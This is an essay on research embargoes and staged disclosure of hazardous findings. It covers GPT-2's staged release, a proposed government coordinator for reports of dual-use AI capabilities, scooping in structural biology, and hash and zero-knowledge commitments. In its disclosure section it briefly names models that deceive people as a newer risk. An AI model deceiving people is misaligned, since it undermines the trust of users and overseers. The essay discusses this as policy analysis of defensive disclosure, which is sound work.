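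The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Its research did not establish whether any group would do so.

OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company thought a detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate in real use. The difference matters because most text isn't machine-written. If a website has a million posts and 1 per cent come from a model, a detector that is 95 per cent accurate on both kinds of text would correctly flag 9,500 posts and wrongly flag 49,500. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would wrongly flag 990. OpenAI released the full model after nine months of staging, still without a detector reliable enough to work alone.

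OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse", but admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat. If ten groups had misused the smaller models and OpenAI had a 10 per cent chance of noticing each one, it would have missed all ten about 35 per cent of the time. A few months without detected misuse of a weak model are also not good evidence about a stronger one.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later said that someone may be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). A developer that waits three months between stages will learn about a harm before the next release only if it appears within those three months. Propaganda campaigns and new kinds of fraud can take longer than that to organise and longer still to uncover.

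### Was it worth doing?

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* describes the media reaction as overblown. OpenAI was partly responsible for that reaction because it had briefed selected journalists before the announcement. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* says this is why so many alarming reports appeared on the same day. If OpenAI's aim was to keep the tool from spammers, seeking publicity for it worked against that aim.

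Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best available tools for detecting their own text. This kind of delay favours defenders the developer already knows. OpenAI's partners had the full model, but Gokaslan and Cohen had tried several times, without success, to contact OpenAI's researchers about technical details.

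Defenders of the decision were thinking mostly about later models. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that considering misuse before release was the only sustainable path for AI research. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that staging had achieved much for GPT-2, which was easy to replicate, but thought it set a useful precedent. Huyen's view seems about right. The direct protection was small and lasted about six months, and nobody can say how much misuse a full release in February would have caused. But the experiment showed that several groups could hold back a similar model for a while without a law or formal agreement.

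Stability AI had less success staging the release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. The company first let people use the model on company computers and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which notes that useful research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years. A gap between stages is useful only if the developer can keep the next stage secret long enough to learn something.

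One possible stage is vetted access to a model, like the early access that selected firms had to Mythos Preview. The choice of recipients then becomes important. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral board choose who gets a model early, partly so that auditors needn't fear losing access if they report something unflattering.

### Telling defenders before the public

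OpenAI's stages mostly concerned how much to release, while *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on who should be told first. The paper uses "dual-use capability" to mean an ability of an AI model that could seriously threaten public safety or security but may also help defenders. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding software flaws automatically.

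The proposed reporting system is modeled on one used in computer security. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, who discovers that a model has a dangerous ability would report it to a coordinator, which Congress would establish within the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to defenders, mainly government agencies and AI companies, but this group could include firms that rent out computing power. This would happen before the public learned of the ability, to give defenders as much time as possible to respond.

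In one hypothetical case, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and the developer use that ability to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the other, someone makes an open-source biological design tool much better at designing pathogens, and the government tracks the field while it gradually develops countermeasures. The head start is more valuable in the first case, because the developer controls the model and repairs can begin at once. With an open-source tool, other people may find the same improvement long before the countermeasures exist.

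Delays within the reporting system can also use up the defenders' head start. If a developer plans to announce a capability in 90 days, the coordinator takes 20 days to assess the report, and officials need another 30 to agree on who is responsible, the defenders have only 40 days left. O'Brien and colleagues considered this lack of clear responsibility a serious gap, especially for newer risks such as models that deceive people. They wanted the president or Congress to name a lead agency for each area in advance.

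They also interviewed experts, many of whom complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company that isn't sure what to report may report everything to avoid liability, which could overwhelm the coordinator with trivial cases. Or it may report too little if it fears that the law won't protect it. They hoped to strengthen the reporting rules in a 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

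Several existing channels do part of the job. AISI and CAISI act as finders when they test models, while FLARE-AI and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse pass on reports of flaws. But a model very good at designing pathogens may have no flaw to report. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could warn one another about such a model through their own arrangement. Microsoft's private work with DNA companies may be the closest match in practice, though Microsoft had to assemble that group specially.

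A permanent government coordinator would have drawbacks. Clark, an early supporter of regulating large training runs, still wants governments to monitor AI more systematically. But Willison quotes his warning that governments rarely give back powers. A law requiring companies to report capabilities would probably be hard to narrow later, even if most of the reports proved useless.

Developers also have a commercial reason to keep quiet, because a report could reveal a training insight to competitors. Staged release helps because defenders usually need to know what a model can do and how soon others may be able to do the same, but seldom how it was trained. The developer can therefore describe the ability early and keep the training method to itself.

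### When warning defenders first doesn't work

A private warning is more likely to leak as more people receive it. If each recipient has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the warning stays secret 96 per cent of the time with four recipients, 67 per cent with 40 and 2 per cent with 400. Warning the few organisations that protect the most people is therefore often better than warning everyone who might benefit. If four companies serve 80 per cent of the users at risk, telling another 36 small ones protects the remaining 20 per cent but makes a leak about eight times as likely. The coordinator could instead give the small companies a finished patch without explaining the attack in detail.

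Sometimes the public has to defend itself. OpenAI expected that people would need to become more sceptical of text they found online, and nobody can give millions of readers that advice privately. When people can defend themselves by knowing that a danger exists, the laboratory should disclose the danger and its significance early but withhold the method.

Warning defenders also achieves little when they can't act in time. If a vaccine takes five years to develop and distribute, a six-month head start covers a tenth of the work. It may still be worth telling the few people who could begin that work, but telling a hundred other officials would increase the risk of a leak without adding protection. Before sending a warning, the coordinator should be able to name something each recipient could do with it. If the coordinator can't do this for most recipients, the laboratory should keep the method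 secret for longer, because most defenders would be no better prepared when a short head start ended.

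## How do credit and priority shorten embargoes?

A researcher who delays publication may lose credit to someone else, while most of the benefit of waiting goes to strangers who never learn they were at risk. Researchers therefore have an incentive to publish sooner than is best for society. This incentive is strongest when several groups are close to the same result.

### When private and social reasons differ

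In the earlier model, it is best for society to withhold a finding while *h*, the harm that secrecy prevents each month, is above *c*, the loss from secrecy. Now suppose the finder also loses *L* units of credit if someone else publishes first, and that this happens at a monthly rate *m*. Each extra month of waiting then costs the finder another *mL* on average. If the hazard is shrinking, the finder will want to publish when

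*h* = *c* + *mL*.

Society has little reason to count *L*, because the credit that one team loses mostly goes to another.

In the example of the shrinking hazard, the best date for society was 10.4 months, however likely someone else was to publish. If *L* is 20, a finder who has an even chance of being beaten to publication every 6 months will want to publish after 5.5 months, and one who has an even chance every 3 months will want to publish after 2.4 months. Voluntary embargoes are therefore shortest where rivals are most likely to publish first.

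When the hazard grows over time, fast rediscovery also weakens society's case for secrecy, so the finder and society agree more often. If the hazard levels off after three doublings, withholding is better for society when the rediscovery half-life is above about 12 months, but a finder with 20 units of credit at stake would withhold only if the half-life were nearly 17 months or longer. Below 12 months, credit pushes the finder towards publishing, which is also better for society. Between 12 and 17 months, the finder will publish a finding that should have stayed secret.

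These figures are for a finder who cares as much about harm to strangers as society does. A finder who cares less will publish sooner. Credit also makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because even a group that thinks publication is slightly harmful may want to publish first.

Credit gives a company less reason to publish when its rivals would also keep the finding private. The company may even profit from the secrecy, but its researchers can't show the work to a future employer, which was part of the complaint at Google DeepMind.

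### Priority races in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Before publishing a structure, they must deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential for two to six months. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the bank's records to find teams that had independently finished the same or a very similar structure before either team's work became public. They identified 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects.

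Finishing second did moderate damage. The second paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than the first, so it still got 44 per cent of the pair's total. It was nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published at all. The order of finish wasn't random, but it was hard to predict from a team's experience or prestige, which makes it more plausible that finishing second caused these differences.

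Scooped scientists received 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and the drop was larger for novices (34 per cent) than for veterans (16 per cent). A prominent laboratory that beat a little-known one got 65 per cent of the citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a prominent one got only 46 per cent. An embargo is therefore riskier for a junior or little-known team.

Scientists greatly overestimate the danger. Hill and Stein asked 822 authors in the field about a hypothetical paper that they had just submitted.

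| | Scientists' average estimate | Result in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing if scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost if scooped | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the chance of being scooped by the share of citations lost gives an expected loss of 16 per cent using the scientists' estimates, but only 0.6 per cent using the data. Telling researchers the real odds might make some of them more willing to wait.

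But a team under embargo could lose more than these teams did. The 21 per cent figure comes from teams that had finished their work and had usually submitted a paper or were about to. Papers scooped before submission to a top journal were rarely, if ever, accepted there. An unsubmitted paper under embargo is in that weaker position.

### Racing and quality

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein looked at how the fear of losing affects the work itself. In their model, a scientist chooses how long to spend on a project, *T*, to maximise

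*e*^(−*rT*) × *P* × *Q*(*T*) × [*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*].

*P* is the project's potential, *Q*(*T*) is its quality after an amount of work *T*, and *r* is the discount rate. With probability *π*, the scientist finishes first and receives a share *a* of the project's value; otherwise, the scientist finishes second and receives the smaller share *b*. Scientists stop sooner when *a* and *b* are further apart, when a rival is more likely to be working on the project, and when rivals tend to start at about the same time. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them most.

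The data fit this prediction. Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. The more important structures were 60 per cent more likely to be in a race, were completed more than two months faster, and were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

To check whether important proteins are harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded structural genomics groups, whose job is to add a wide range of structures to the database and who care less about publishing first. Quality fell less with importance in those groups, which suggests that competition explains at least part of the drop. Other scientists eventually recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

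An embargo is probably even harder to sustain than careful work, because spending longer on a project improves the scientist's own paper, while waiting for a defence mainly protects other people.

### How far does this apply to machine learning?

Machine-learning researchers routinely post preprints and can establish priority within days of finishing a paper. By contrast, 80 per cent of the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey said they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication. A machine-learning researcher who accepts an embargo therefore gives up an unusually quick way of claiming credit. The field's big conferences have deadlines spread through the year, so a rival seldom has to wait more than a few months to submit.

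If a team faced an even chance of being scooped during a six-month embargo, and the penalty were also 21 per cent, it would lose about 10 per cent of its citations on average, compared with 0.6 per cent in structural biology. The penalty in machine learning may be different, though. A second paper on a protein adds little because the protein has only one correct structure, but two machine-learning papers on the same idea can both be useful because they may use different methods and tests.

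The direction of the effect probably carries over to AI even if its size doesn't. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that varied how competitive a project seemed to researchers from several sciences. Those who thought they had strong competition expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. In AI, a safety review would be an easy check to shorten.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

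The British agency GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret. The three employees who made it could not publish, despite the incentive to claim credit. In 1970, James Ellis showed that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised essentially the same system as Cocks. Although the academics had no hint that GCHQ had succeeded, Ellis's idea stayed secret for just under seven years and Cocks's method for only about four.

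GCHQ didn't publicly credit its own researchers until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then, the methods were named after the academics. Twenty years of silence after the academics published could not keep the mathematics from anyone, although it did hide how much GCHQ had known. An employer with strict rules can evidently keep its staff from publishing for credit, but it can't stop outsiders from making the same discovery, and its staff may go unrecognized long after the discovery is public.

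### Sealed notes and cryptographic hashes

Scientists have long been able to prove they knew something without revealing it. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed notes since the eighteenth century. It records the date and keeps each note closed until the author asks to open it or a century has passed. Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent the Academy a note on random processes in February 1940 and died that June. When the Academy opened the note in 2000, mathematicians saw that he had anticipated important results that others had since published. He received credit for the work, but other mathematicians could not use it while the note was sealed.

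A cryptographic hash does the same job without a trusted keeper. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find a second file that matches it. A laboratory could use one as follows:

1. It describes its finding in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 64 characters.
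3. It publishes those characters somewhere that independently records the date.
4. When the embargo ends, it publishes the file. Anyone can hash it again and check that the characters match.

The random number prevents a rival from guessing the file's contents. Without it, if the file recorded only which of 1,000 possible settings worked best, a rival could hash all 1,000 versions and see which one matched.

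Anthropic used hashes in this way when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. At the time, more than 99 per cent of the software flaws that the model had found were still unpatched. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of documents describing some of the flaws and attacks. They promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. They published the hashes so that people could hold Anthropic to its claims, but the hashes would also help to establish priority.

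A hash proves only that a file existed, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could have been empty. A hash doesn't show that the finding is correct, or that whoever published the hash made the discovery. A laboratory could also hash ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true.

A complete public list of hashes makes that last trick easier to spot. Anthropic's (2026) disclosure ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026. Each entry starts as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds a severity rating once it has reported the flaw, and the software's name only when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list. However, the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash, so a sceptic should rely on the date when outsiders could first see the entry.

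A hash that proves when a researcher had a result may still earn them little credit. The Protein Data Bank already gives scientists a confidential, dated record of their work, yet Hill and Stein treat the first team to release publicly as the winner because the field notices the public release. Journals and employers would have to agree to reward the date of the hash instead.

### Google's zero-knowledge proof

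A zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret has a particular property. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers. The proof shows anyone that the program ran correctly and returned 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google used such a proof in March 2026 for research on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and many other systems. Its researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break this cryptography with fewer computing resources. No existing quantum computer is nearly large enough, but replacing the vulnerable systems will take years. Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google wanted to let others check its resource estimates without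 giving attackers a guide.

The secret was a quantum circuit, a sequence of operations, for the calculation that an attack repeats many times. Google's paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), published hashes of two circuits and proved upper limits on their size. One used at most 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and 2.7 million of the most resource-intensive operations. The proof showed that each circuit gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. The circuit's hash determined the inputs, so Google couldn't simply pick easy ones. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have had about a one-in-8,000 chance of passing.

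The proof was only as reliable as the program that did the checking. In April, the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in that program to produce a valid-looking proof for an impossible circuit that supposedly needed none of the resource-intensive operations. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

The secret lasted two months. On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His smallest circuit needed 1,192 qubits, slightly more than Google's, but only about 2.4 million of the resource-intensive operations. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the original improvement, congratulated him the same day in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026).

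Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, because an earlier paper by his team had already explained a key technique. He also thinks that announcing a secret draws people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. Google's announcement led directly to an open contest to design such circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes such a contest for the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Gidney also objects that criminals and spies can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the method. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

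We can't tell from one case how much the announcement sped up the reproduction. Schrottenloher was already an expert on the problem, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), and he had Google's earlier paper to work from. But the proof did protect Google's claim to have been first, which nobody seems to dispute. Researchers who would otherwise publish everything to secure credit could therefore have a good reason to use such a proof, provided the announcement doesn't give away too much.

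Few AI findings would suit this method, because a computer must be able to check the claim. A laboratory might prove that a secret program solves a set of test problems, but proving that a training method halves costs could mean repeating the training inside the proof, which would be extremely expensive. No program can confirm that a newly designed molecule is poisonous.

### Making it less costly to come second

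Researchers could wait longer to publish if losing a race did them less damage. In the shrinking-hazard example, with a 50% chance of losing the race every 6 months, cutting the credit at stake from 20 units to 5 would move the finder's preferred publication date from 5.5 months to 8.9.

Some journals now offer scoop protection, meaning they will still consider a paper for a limited time (six months at *PLOS Biology*) after a rival publishes the same result. This could remove much of the penalty for being scooped, because Hill and Stein found that the citation gap shrank from 21 per cent to 4 per cent when they compared papers in the same journal. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) simulated a competitive research community in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* and found that larger rewards for second papers reduced the damage that racing did to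 reliability. Their model also suggests that faster journals can make research worse, which is a concern for a field that moves as quickly as machine learning.

Ordinary scoop protection is too short for many embargoes. Some machine-learning conferences tell reviewers to treat other papers as simultaneous work, but only if they appeared within the previous few months. Suppose a team withholds a finding for 18 months and a rival publishes in month 6. A six-month grace period that starts with the rival's publication ends in month 12, when the team still can't submit. The period should start when the embargo ends, and the team should have to produce a hash or sealed note from before the rival's publication.

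Protecting priority for everyone who holds back a result would encourage people to claim discoveries and then withhold them. Competition for priority helps get useful knowledge published. Journals should therefore reserve the longer protection for findings that an independent reviewer agreed were too dangerous to publish.

Rival finders can also agree to publish together. In 2017, several teams independently discovered the Meltdown processor flaw and reported it to the manufacturers. Because the manufacturers received all the reports, they knew that the teams had found the same flaw. The teams published a joint paper in January 2018 and shared the credit. The embargo ended six days early because outsiders had begun to work out the flaw from changes to the Linux operating system. AI laboratories would need a trusted coordinator to recognize when they had found the same method, because comparing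 hashes of their descriptions would reveal a match only if the files were identical.

Employers can reward unpublished work directly. The structural genomics groups offer encouraging evidence, because their scientists published only about 20 per cent of their structures in journals and rushed the important ones less than other teams did. An AI laboratory could count withheld findings towards pay and promotion after a confidential review. That wouldn't help researchers who wanted to leave, so the laboratory could also let an outside reviewer confirm to a new employer that they had made an important discovery, without describing it. Junior researchers need this most, since they lose the most when someone else publishes first.
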